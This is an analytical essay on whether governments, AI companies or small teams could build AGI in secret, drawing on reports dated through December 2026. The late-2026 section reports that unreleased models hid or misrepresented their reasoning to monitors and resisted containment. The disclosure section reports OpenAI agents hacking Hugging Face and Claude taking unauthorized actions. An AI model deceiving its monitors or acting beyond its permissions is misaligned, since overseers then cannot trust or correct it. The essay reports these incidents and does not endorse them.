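The United States has no publicly announced government project to build AGI, and its visible policy works through companies. In September 2026 six AI firms signed a voluntary accord with President Trump covering internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Days later Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury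 Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The choice of Clayton suggests that the White House sees AI partly as an intelligence matter, but it doesn't show that his agencies are building a model of their own.

China's government has a longer record of directing technology from the top. The commission traces it from Project 596, which produced an atomic bomb in 1964, to large research programs that began in 1986 and 1997. AGI is now an official goal, and the Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* describes it as a top priority in the Communist Party's technology planning. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, founded in 2020 with support from the city and the science ministry, openly pursues AGI. *Wuhan's AI Development*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown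 University, describes more AGI initiatives in that city and the computing centers they rely on.

Analysts disagree about how centralized China's pursuit of AGI is. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* describes a bottom-up movement that gradually gained influence in Beijing, rather than a Manhattan Project. It says Chinese researchers were responding to a shortage of compute, and that they tend to expect human-level intelligence to require interaction with the physical world. This is compatible with a more centralized account if the Party adopted a goal that scientists were already pursuing. OODA Loop's *Stargate of China plan emerges to challenge US as AI superpower* cites an Epoch AI estimate that China has 15% of global computing power and the United States about three-quarters. A large covert project in China would have to take chips from companies that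 already have too few.

China's armed forces might have somewhere to house a secret AGI project. Strider's *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025) says that China had built or announced more than 250 AI data centers by mid-2024, and that at least 88 of the 856 organizations involved had documented ties to the military, the defense industry or organizations under American sanctions. Strider sells this kind of intelligence, which gives it some interest in alarming results, and a tie to the military is weak evidence of a secret AGI project. Still, an outsider looking at one of these data centers could not be sure who was using it.

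### Are intelligence agencies secretly ahead?

Some people suspect that an agency such as the NSA already has AI well beyond anything companies have built. Intelligence agencies have had secret leads before, as when GCHQ discovered public-key cryptography years before academics did. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) notes that the NSA claims to be the largest American employer of mathematicians, and that the last American codebreaking successes documented in detail date from the Second World War. The agencies can also spend money without publicly explaining how they use it. The US government publishes its total intelligence spending, roughly $100 billion a year in the mid-2020s, but keeps most of the details secret.

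In December 2026 it emerged that the US government had been keeping secret an important discovery about encryption. On December 2 the NSA and two other American agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use" (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*). The agencies did not name the systems or the companies. The next day Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told journalists that the discovery was new and valid, and that his agency had learned of it through classified channels. He said questions about who had made it were "for NSA" (Martin 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

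Anthropic and OpenAI partly settled this on December 5, when they said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models and had promptly told the government (Anthropic, 2026). So the secret began with commercial AI, and the agencies learned of it from the companies.

Soghoian still asks whether the NSA had found the weaknesses first, and says that only people with access to classified information can tell. The NSA told operators of the most sensitive American networks to remove several encryption methods that were not on its approved list. That could mean it knew something, but it might simply insist on larger safety margins for those networks. Whitehouse's use of the word "new" suggests that the NSA had not found the weaknesses, since his agency is part of GCHQ, the NSA's closest partner. This isn't conclusive, because the NSA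 may not tell GCHQ everything.

Even if the NSA did know, that would be a lead in mathematics. Three people made GCHQ's discoveries without expensive equipment, whereas a lead in frontier AI takes enormous numbers of chips. OpenAI's computing fleet drew 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. At Epoch AI's figure of $30 billion per gigawatt, matching it would cost about $57 billion, more than half of a year's American intelligence spending. An agency could spread the cost over several years, but it would have to buy from the few chipmakers whose sales analysts already count. Even if it owned all of the roughly one million H100-equivalents that Koopmanschap and Barten expect to remain unaccounted for, it would have less compute than OpenAI was using. It would also need researchers, most of whom work for AI companies.

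The agencies' statements and actions also suggest that they depend on commercial models. A former researcher at a leading AI company told Gladstone that "the government doesn't really know what's going on in the labs". In June 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that advanced AI hacking tools would be widely available within months. CyberScoop's *Five Eyes alliance say advanced AI hacking models months away* reports that the warning concerned the capabilities of frontier models like Anthropic's and OpenAI's, and that it cited no classified sources. This is weaker evidence than the chips, because agencies might leave out what they know from their own systems.

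It is quite plausible that agencies at least know about the companies' best models and findings well before the public does. They may also be able to decide when the public finds out. Reuters, citing anonymous sources, reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic paused AI research on cryptography at the NSA's request (*NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, The Jerusalem Post). Anthropic paused its work in October 2026, two months before the public warning. The NSA is now considering whether to require security clearances for such work and a "first look" at important findings. An agency that already had much better AI would have less need for a first look, although it might want one to stop others from publishing.

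Reuters could not establish whether the rules would be binding or how anyone would enforce them. Governments rarely require clearances for theoretical science, and these would be the strictest American restrictions on cryptography since the 1990s. OpenAI's Sam Altman said the government was right to decide "who sees what when". If other companies agree, a state can have secret AI capabilities without building any AI itself, by asking the people who found them to keep quiet.

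That secrecy became hard to keep as soon as the government had to warn people. The NSA could not protect networks without telling their operators what to remove. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, inferred from the NSA's removal list that the hidden discovery might be an attack on a common family of codes called 256-bit elliptic curves. Bruce Schneier, another well-known security expert, said a reliable source had told him much the same. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) recounts how rumors spread meanwhile and the price of bitcoin fell sharply. The companies and the White House then issued coordinated statements to calm people. An agency that only wanted to attack foreign networks could have avoided all this by saying nothing, but its own country's systems would have stayed vulnerable.

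### Beijing Military City

A construction project can also lead people to suspect a hidden program. Beijing Military City, being built southwest of the Chinese capital, covers about 1,500 acres, ten times the area of the Pentagon. *China building military base 10x larger than the Pentagon*, a Straight Arrow News report on a *Financial Times* investigation, describes around 100 cranes, underground facilities joined by tunnels, closed hiking trails, and signs that forbid drones and photography.

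In *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, Webster suggests that the complex might hide a data center. He reasons that it has plenty of room and an excuse for heavy security, and that a nearby lake could cool the computers and partly mask their heat. He calls this his personal opinion and says there is no public evidence of large-scale AI computing there, but he also says that a Chinese government committed to a covert AGI program would try to conceal any evidence.

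But everything known about the site is just as likely if it is only a military headquarters. A command center built to survive a war would also have tunnels, guards and closed roads. The evidence therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1 under Bayes' rule, so someone who gave the theory a 1% chance before hearing about the tunnels should still give it about 1%. The remark about concealment explains why the lack of evidence might not lower that figure by much, but it doesn't raise it.

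A very large substation, rows of generators or industrial cooling equipment would make it more likely that the site houses an AGI project, though a big headquarters also needs some of these. Chip deliveries or a defector's account would be more convincing. American analysts could do harm by mistaking the site for an AGI project, because their government might respond by speeding up its own program or considering an attack on the complex.

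### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that states will threaten preventive sabotage and carry it out against any rival that makes an aggressive bid to dominate through AI. It calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because both would be destroyed.

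States fear that a rival with superintelligence might gain a permanent military advantage, or might lose control of the system and endanger everyone. Either fear would give a state reason to stop the rival's project while it still could. If each side knows that the other will do this, neither gains by racing, and both slow down. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a range of increasingly severe possible attacks, from hacking and corrupting the models to destroying data centers or the factories that supply their chips. The threat of such attacks might be enough to deter a rival.

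For the threat to work, however, each side has to know how far the other has got. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that this is harder than Hendrycks and his co-authors acknowledge. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* similarly argues, in discussing the nuclear analogy, that great powers may not recognize the critical threshold before a rival crosses it, although people often assume they will. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* adds that the red lines are unclear as well as hard to monitor, and expresses doubt that sabotage could reliably stop progress.

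The objection is strong because what matters most to MAIM is also what is easiest to hide. Satellites can find a gigawatt data center, but they can't tell whether its models are about to automate AI research. A simple condition shows how dangerous that uncertainty could be. A state that weighs only its own losses will attack when:

p × L > C

Here p is the probability that the rival is about to cross the threshold, L is the loss the state expects if it does, and C is the loss it expects from attacking, including from retaliation. If the state thinks L is 50 times as large as C, it will attack whenever p is above 2%. A rival that is nowhere near the threshold may find it very hard to prove that p is below 2%, especially if it has secrets to protect. But if attacking would start a nuclear war, C might be nearly as large as L, and the state might do nothing even when it was fairly sure that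 the rival was about to cross the threshold. Governments don't calculate this neatly, but small differences in what they believe about a hidden project could decide whether they attack it.

The threat also gives states a reason to hide and harden their projects. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) considers a scenario in which better surveillance and security make hacking and covert sabotage infeasible, leaving only missile strikes, and calls that situation dangerously unstable. A state that couldn't see a project clearly or interfere with it covertly would have to bomb it or accept it.

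*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, restates the central prediction that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. That may well be right, and it doesn't depend on perfect intelligence, because states have attacked suspected weapons programs on incomplete evidence before. But it predicts only that states will make threats, not that the threats will keep the peace. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves say stabilizing measures are necessary.

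Spies might supply some of the missing information, though perhaps not equally to both sides. Gladstone says that China can spy freely on American companies but American agencies can't, and that Beijing may at times know more about OpenAI's advances than Washington does. The public doesn't know how much the United States can learn about the work in Chinese laboratories. If one side learns much less than the other, it has more reason to fear a surprise, and its rival has more to gain from revealing some of its work.

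A state that was far from AGI could let foreign inspectors test its models, and would become a less likely target if rivals believed the results, but a state that was close would have good reason to refuse. Over time, rivals would start to treat refusal as evidence that a state was close, unless they accepted that a government far from AGI might also refuse, to protect its companies' methods or its military's plans.

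## Why would a large firm hide its most capable systems?

Unlike a government, which can fund a secret project with taxes, an AI company has to earn or raise the money. So far, the best way to do both has been to sell access to its strongest model. A company will hide that model only if it expects to gain more from secrecy than it would lose in sales, investment and reputation.

### Why companies show off

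In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) put Anthropic's annualized revenue (current sales scaled to a full year) above $65 billion in August 2026. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculates that the combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026. Companies can use more revenue to buy more compute, which helps them build the next model.

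A company that stopped improving its public models would soon face cheaper competition. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI. Cloutier and colleagues consider two of these open-weight models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, good enough for many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow fast.

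A successful product also helps a firm attract investors, who look at user numbers, and recruit researchers. Top researchers can get a good salary from any of several companies, and many want to work on something their friends have heard of. Some founders also enjoy releasing products.

Prestige is a more complicated motive, because a company can gain it by announcing a model and refusing to sell it. The AI critic Gary Marcus thinks Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, he complains that the company first presented the model as too dangerous to release, then added some guardrails and sold it to anyone who could pay. He compares this to 2019, when OpenAI called GPT-2 too dangerous to release in a post co-written by several future founders of Anthropic. The events also fit Anthropic's own account, since a model could be dangerous without safeguards and acceptable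 with them. But Marcus is right that withholding a model can be good advertising, and a company that withheld one for this reason would want everyone to know it existed.

### What a launch gives away

A launch shows competitors what is possible, and often hints at how to do it. In *How useful is the information you get*, an essay on Redwood Research's blog, Buck and Anders give OpenAI's reasoning models as an example. OpenAI said little at first about how it used trial and error to train models to reason step by step. Buck has heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed the other companies already knew the method. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic also knew how best to divide compute between a bigger model and more training data, but neither company made this public before Google's DeepMind published the answer as the "Chinchilla" scaling laws.

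Competitors can also copy a model by training their own on its answers, which is called distillation. Buck and Anders think open-weight developers probably did a lot of this. Distillation requires access to the answers, so keeping a model in-house prevents it unless someone breaks in. Without those answers to train on, open-weight developers might fall further behind than their current four-month lag.

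A firm may also stay silent because it fears how the public and the government would react. AI Futures Project predicts that the leaders of an AGI project will fear a public backlash, and that in private they may also fear a forced slowdown or shutdown. Some may worry that the government would take over the company. The group still expects even unscrupulous leaders to tell the White House about the model. If they hid it from the president and an employee talked, the president might close the project. A president who already knew, and who had agreed to help keep the technology from China, would be more likely to see the employee as a traitor. A company with these fears would therefore tell a few senior officials early but delay telling everyone else.

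Preparing a model for the public also takes work that doesn't help the company's own research. Patel (2026) lists some of this work in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*. Engineers have to build misuse filters and an interface, and arrange secure hosting with cloud companies. Lawyers and press officers have to prepare for the launch. The model may need extra training in tasks that Anthropic's researchers don't need it to do, such as making slides and animated videos.

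### When the model's main job is research

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a well-known podcast on AI, argues that the balance between these motives will change once AI does much of the work of improving AI. The leading company would then lose much more by releasing its best model, and gain less.

Preparing a launch takes engineers away from speeding up research, and the delay matters more when research is moving quickly. Patel also expects releases to become unpopular. He thinks AI is a year or two from automating some office jobs from start to finish, though he says there is no sign of this in the data yet. If each new model clearly threatened another group of workers, companies might prefer to improve their systems privately.

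The benefits fall because the company expects to earn far more by reaching superintelligence first than by selling its current models for a few more months. *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) quotes Patel, who supports this with figures from a leaked letter by the investment fund Situational Awareness. According to the letter, Anthropic's own staff and systems account for about a third of all Claude use, up from less than 10% in the first half of 2026. More than 70% of the company's compute goes to training, experiments and its own use of Claude. Patel concludes that these are research companies that "happen to be serving users on the way".

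The figures are one fund's estimates, and they do not show that Anthropic wants fewer customers. By the same estimates, Anthropic earns tens of billions of dollars a year from less than 30% of its compute, which is a good reason to keep serving them. Based on Todd's numbers, revenue from releasing models also seems to be growing faster than ever. Patel's argument still holds as long as the prize for winning grows even faster, which depends on whether a company's leaders believe that an intelligence explosion is close and that the winner will keep its advantage.

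Whether a firm hides its most capable systems also depends on how close its competitors are. Closely matched companies might all keep releasing models that each would prefer to hide. Buck and Anders expected competition to shorten the delay between training and release in the near term, because no company could hold back a leading model for long without losing ground. They thought the delay could grow if one company pulled clearly ahead, for example because its AI was speeding up its research.

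Patel wants companies to let the public use a model for at least 90 days before using it to build a successor. His explanation of their motives is convincing even to someone who dislikes that rule. It also suggests a reasonably clear sign to watch for, which is a company that seems well ahead but releases less.

### Paying for a long silence

Whether a company could afford to withhold its best model for a year or more depends partly on what an intelligence explosion would cost, which nobody knows. Rough extrapolations from the price of training runs range from $70 million to $2 trillion. The midpoint on a logarithmic scale is about $12 billion, so $10 billion to $100 billion is a reasonable range to test.

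At Epoch AI's figure of $30 billion per gigawatt, that range would buy 0.33 to 3.3 gigawatts of data center capacity. OpenAI was already using 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, so the leading companies have about the right amount of hardware and would only have to keep paying for it.

At its August rate, Anthropic's revenue would reach $10 billion in about eight weeks and $100 billion in about 18 months. Some of that has to pay for other costs, including the computers that serve its customers. But if the leaked letter is accurate, the company already uses most of its compute for research and internal work, so it could fund a secret effort mostly by redirecting its current spending.

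The risk is that customers would leave. Suppose, for illustration, that a company with $65 billion in annual revenue stopped improving its public model. Open-weight models catch up after four months, and its revenue then falls by half:

$65 billion × 4/12 + $32.5 billion × 8/12 ≈ $43 billion

That is a loss of about $22 billion over the year. The remaining revenue would still cover a secret program in the lower part of the range if serving customers was cheap enough. The firm might lose more from the growth it gave up. Todd estimates that Anthropic's revenue has been growing tenfold a year, although he isn't sure this can continue.

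A company could keep its best model and sell a weaker one, as long as the weaker one stayed slightly better than the cheap alternatives. It could use the hidden model to train a smaller one that costs less to run and reveals less about the company's methods. It could also sell the hidden model's finished work. Buck and Anders point out that tools such as OpenAI's Codex and Deep Research already put a layer of software between the customer and the model, which makes it harder to tell what the model can do alone. Or the company could offer limited access to a few businesses that would pay a great deal, such as trading firms.

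Outside money is available on this scale. OpenAI raised $40 billion in a single round in 2025, and Chevron, ExxonMobil and Shell paid for most of the $54 billion Gorgon gas project in Australia. The gas companies knew what they were buying, but investors in a hidden model would want some evidence that it existed, and each investor who saw the evidence could leak it. Anthropic has had an additional problem since November 2026, because it is now a listed company with a share price anyone can watch.

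So far investors seem willing to tolerate some withholding. On November 30 Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei published an essay describing a pause in new frontier releases and a delay to the company's next model. Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading that day, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), after falling below their $83 offer price the week before. One morning's trading is little evidence of the cause, but it doesn't support the idea that shareholders would immediately punish a company for holding a model back.

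On these numbers, a market leader could probably afford to hide its best model for a year, especially if it kept selling other good models. Hiding it for several years at the top of the cost range would be much harder without investors or a government that knew what they were funding.

### How far ahead are the internal models?

In a 2025 essay for AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo guessed that a frontier capability typically exists for three to nine months before its developer announces it. The cases with known dates roughly agree, but the length of the gap depends on which events are used to mark its start and end.

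Buck and Anders report that OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before its release. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Some of the seven months went into making the pretrained model usable. OpenAI hid o1 for longer, at least ten months if the count starts with Q*.

Amodei wrote in January 2025 that Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to twelve months earlier. Anthropic had released two models under that name, in June and October 2024, and he did not say which one he meant. The delay between training and release could have been anywhere from two to nine months.

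| Model | Earliest known date inside the company | What the public got, and when | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | August 2022, end of pretraining | Release, March 2023 | About 7 months |
| o1 | November 2023 at the latest, as Q* | Release, September 2024 | At least 10 months |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Early 2024, training | Release, June or October 2024 | 2 to 9 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | February 24, 2026, first internal use | Test results, April 7, 2026 | 6 weeks |
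| Anthropic's August 2026 internal model | August 2026 | Unreleased on December 5, 2026 | At least 3 months so far |

The gap for Mythos looks short because it ends with published results, not with a product that anyone could use. Kokotajlo's guess was also about announcements, so Mythos was announced sooner than he expected and o1 later. The table also leaves out any model that its developer never mentioned, which would have the longest gap.

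Buck and Anders estimated the gap differently, by asking how useful inside information is. Buck guesses that joining a frontier company would teach him about as much as seeing 2.5 months into the future, which he says is close to the median answer of the company staff he has asked. He stresses that he isn't very sure of the number. He also already hears a lot of gossip from friends in the industry, so someone who relies on newspapers would presumably learn more from joining.

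A gap of constant length also contains more progress as research speeds up. METR studied Anthropic in October 2026 and concluded that its models' capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because of AI's own contribution. METR's uncertainty range was about 1.3 to 3 times as fast, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. At double speed, a six-month gap contains a year of progress at the old rate, with a range of about 8 to 18 months.

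*Model access for third parties* expects public models to trail the best internal ones by three to six months. It estimates that, with this lag, insiders' advantage in research speed could grow from 2-fold to 60-fold as AI increasingly speeds up research. The upper figure is very speculative because it assumes that the acceleration itself keeps accelerating. But the gap could matter more even if no company became more secretive.

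In September 2026, Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's Codex, called the company's Astra model "probably our biggest competitive advantage while it wasn't generally available" (quoted in Liberty, 2026, *Living One Model Ahead*). He said that it had made his colleagues so productive that they moved some plans forward by six months. Sottiaux was promoting a product, and people are poor judges of their own productivity. His remark is still evidence of a motive for keeping a model private, because it shows that at least one senior employee saw the period before release as valuable in itself.

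### The position in late 2026

*AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report of November 24, drew on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than anything they had sold, and that researchers had struggled to contain or control these models in tests. Some of the models had hidden their reasoning or written misleading accounts of it for the people monitoring them. Many employees no longer thought the companies could release the models safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, and others wanted to stop training new models.

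Both companies replied without denying that such models existed. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage.

The report relies on anonymous sources and doesn't quantify "far more powerful." Several sources also feared that executives would put profit before safety, so they had reason to describe the models in alarming terms. But the companies themselves soon provided some support for the claim. On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of its models from GPT-3.5 onward, including an unreleased one from November. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better.

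Anthropic followed in early December. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published a similar record from the first Claude onward, along with the company's internal scores for overall capability. The charts include three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, labeled only as "internal models". According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), by the Chinese AI news outlet 机器之心, the November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest public model. Companies had long treated such loss curves as some of their most sensitive information. They published them as part of a discussion about slowing down, since Pachocki had proposed that companies agree on a common limit on pretraining loss until they could monitor and understand their models well enough.

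Amodei's essay of November 30 confirmed that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models. He said this was to let safety and security catch up with development, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. By itself, a pause in releases widens the gap between a company's internal and public models, because work inside the company continues. But Anthropic also postponed the full internal deployment of one frontier model and delayed pretraining its next one from November until at least January, and both steps tend to narrow the gap.

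Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successors. Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days, and The Straits Times attributes the shorter wait to competition and pressure from investors. After the 14 days, Anthropic can use the model for this work whether or not it has released the model publicly.

The safety explanation for withholding is at least partly credible, since the company has given up sales and research time. But withholding a model for safety also serves some commercial motives, because rivals can't distill the model and the company can keep using it internally. Outsiders who know only that a model hasn't been released can't tell how much each reason contributed.

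### How hidden models become known

The public has learned more about unreleased models from mathematical results than from products. An Anthropic mathematician proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years, with help from a Claude model the company had kept for research. An unreleased OpenAI model helped produce proofs for hundreds of other problems. Mills cites both as signs of the capabilities the companies have not released.

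A proof that mathematicians have checked shows that the system can do at least this much. It doesn't show how many attempts failed, how much compute the successful one took, or whether the same model can run a business or write a virus. Companies also choose which results to publish. Publishing a mathematical theorem brings prestige and little danger, but Anthropic and OpenAI took their discoveries about encryption to the government first, so anyone who judged the models only by their developers' announcements would have missed those discoveries.

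Firms have less control over what accidents reveal. OpenAI's agents drew attention to an unreleased system when they hacked into Hugging Face in the summer. On September 1, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026) reported a similar problem at Anthropic, which made an internal training run national news. Such reports reveal what went wrong, but usually much less about what the model does well.

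Staff add more details, deliberately or in passing, as Sottiaux did. Outsiders then guess at the rest, often wrongly. After the Mythos leak in March, a host on Bankless' *Claude Mythos* discussed what would follow if Mythos were a hundred times better than Claude Opus 4.6, and called that a conservative assumption.

Even basic facts about a model can remain unclear for months. Some outsiders estimated from Anthropic's total computing supply that it had trained Mythos with about 10²⁷ operations. In December Sam McCandlish, the company's chief architect, said that people often overestimated the size of its training runs. He said that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had each used less than 10²⁶ operations, and many far less. Mythos may be an exception, since he said only "most". But if frontier models can be trained with so little computation,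 a secret one would be even easier to hide among a large company's other work.

METR's work at Anthropic shows how much can stay hidden even when a company lets evaluators in. METR saw extensive confidential data and published its main conclusions. But according to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact the report and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative before publication. Anthropic said these details might help its competitors move faster. METR was allowed to say that material had been redacted and whether its findings relied on it, so readers know that the evidence exists and roughly what it supports, but they can't check it.

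A company can also obscure its progress through its choice of words. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, which gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

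The public sentence was defensible, and the difference between 1.97 and 2 is meaningless. But Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of the pace as important, and readers who saw "not yet" could not tell how close the pace was to doubling. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Amodei has acknowledged the general problem. He wrote in September that Anthropic's reports run to hundreds of pages, but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, 2026).

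Large firms have thus kept the capabilities of their best systems partly secret for months at a time, and they have the money and motives to do it for longer. That doesn't mean they could hide a whole project. Everyone in the table was already watching OpenAI and Anthropic when those companies trained the models. Their public business also made the secrecy possible, because customers paid for the research, ordinary workloads disguised the training runs, and nobody found it suspicious that hundreds of AI researchers worked in the same office. A company that tried to hide its existence would have none of these three advantages.

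## Could an independent inventor or small team build AGI unnoticed?

If AGI depends more on a new idea than on a large cluster, an independent inventor or small team could build it with hardware that nobody tracks. They would have no famous products to hide the project behind, but they might not need any, because their electricity bill would look ordinary and only a few people would know the secret.

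### AGI on a gaming computer

Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain for clues about how to make AGI safe, argues in detail that an independent inventor or small team could build AGI unnoticed. In *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025), he predicts that large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude, will never become AGI. One of his tests for AGI is whether an AI could found a company and bring it to $1 billion in annual revenue with no human help. He expects someone to find a different, more brain-like learning algorithm that can do this.

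Byrnes's main evidence is the brain. The cortex, its outer layer, consists of roughly 100 million copies of much the same circuit, and the genome that describes the whole brain is fairly small. He concludes that the underlying algorithm must be fairly simple, although researchers haven't found it after decades of work.

Byrnes guesses that one gaming graphics card would be enough even to train such a system, though he expects researchers to use something like ten H100s. He also guesses that once the system did anything impressive, it would take at most 30 person-years of further work to reach superintelligence. *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario, allows millions of person-years for the same step. With costs this low, the developers wouldn't need to sell anything and could spend their time improving the system. Byrnes thinks they would get from the first impressive results to superintelligence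 in two years at most.

Byrnes expects the key ideas to come from researchers who openly publish small experiments that few people take seriously. A team could go unnoticed for years without trying to hide, because its work looked unimportant, and would have a secret to keep only near the end.

### Cheap to run, but cheap to train?

In an earlier essay, *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (Byrnes, 2023), he estimated what it would take to run an AGI that somebody had already trained and spent a few years making efficient. He treats the brain's own computation as an upper bound:

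10¹⁴ synapses × 0.1 to 1 signals per second × 1 operation per signal = 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ operations per second

An Nvidia RTX 4090, a high-end gaming card of the time, performs 8.3 × 10¹³ floating-point operations per second. Byrnes estimated a 75% chance that one gaming PC with this card could run an AI as good at science as the mathematician John von Neumann, at human speed. He thinks the requirement could be much lower, because a program can use the brain's methods without simulating its cells. Similarly, a laptop can multiply two numbers far faster than it can simulate the transistors of a pocket calculator doing the same multiplication.

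A reader commenting on *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* objected that gaming cards reach such speeds only on dense blocks of arithmetic, while the brain's signals are sparse and scattered. Byrnes first thought that an adult brain stores at most about 10 gigabytes, but raised this to 100 after considering people who have memorized thousands of books. That is more than the card's own memory holds, though he stands by his overall estimate. If he is badly wrong, he thinks the most likely reason is that researchers will miss some principle that makes the brain efficient and use far more hardware to compensate.

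An inventor also has to train the system, and the amount of computation this takes is enormously uncertain. Raising a person to be a competent engineer at 20 takes about 20 times as much brain computation as one year of that engineer's work. Byrnes contrasts this with an estimate by Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, that training an AI could take several hundred million times as much computation as running it for a year. The table shows what each assumption implies if an H100 costs $3 an hour to rent and runs at 40% of its peak speed.

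| Assumption about training | Operations | Time on ten H100s | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thousandth of GPT-4's compute (Byrnes, 2025) | 2 × 10²² | 29 days | $21,000 |
| 20 years at 10¹⁴ operations per second | 6 × 10²² | 3 months | $66,000 |
| As much as GPT-4 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 80 years | $21 million |
| As much as the 10²⁶ that most of 2026's Claude models stayed below | 10²⁶ | 400 years | $105 million |
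| 300 million years at 10¹⁴ operations per second | 10³⁰ | 4 million years | $1 trillion |

An AGI that runs on one gaming card might cost $66,000 to train if it learns as efficiently as a person, or $1 trillion if Karnofsky's ratio applies. Byrnes admits he has no great explanation for the gap between the two ratios. He adds that the gap may matter less than it seems, because someone could steal a trained model and adapt it cheaply. But somebody else would have to build an AGI before a thief could secretly have one.

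### Why a large company would probably get there first

So far, the best AI has come from organizations with the most hardware. Between March 2025 and March 2026, OpenAI and Google DeepMind set every new record on Epoch AI's index of overall capability. Language models have also done things that Byrnes's argument would not lead us to expect. In 2025, he doubted that they could go far beyond existing human knowledge, and cited the Riemann hypothesis as a problem that nobody had solved despite a $1 million prize. In November 2026, a mathematician proved the hypothesis with help from AI. This makes a wholly new kind of AI look less necessary, although helping with a proof is not the same as running a company alone.

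Good ideas can also be hard to recognize on small machines. Earlier researchers had estimated that better algorithms made language models 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested the key innovations at small scale and could account for less than a tenfold gain. Some of the most important improvements help more as compute grows, as Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* also describes. An inventor with ten chips might try the right idea, see a small benefit and abandon it.

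*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) found that eight H100s would have been enough for half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Renting eight H100s at $3 an hour each costs about $210,000 a year. The compute needed for the more demanding innovations has doubled every year, but a small team could take those from published papers and work only on the missing piece, provided that piece needed little compute. The team would also have to pay for all the ideas that failed.

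Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, made the most direct reply to Byrnes, in the comments on *Foom & Doom 1*. He expects the new method to be inefficient at first, and a large cluster to make up for that. He argues that someone with far more hardware would use a cruder version to automate much of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. As an example, he cites the board game Go, where programs took many years to progress from weak human play to the top. He estimates that AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go and chess, would have needed 30 to 300 times more compute to go from skilled human play to strongly superhuman play.

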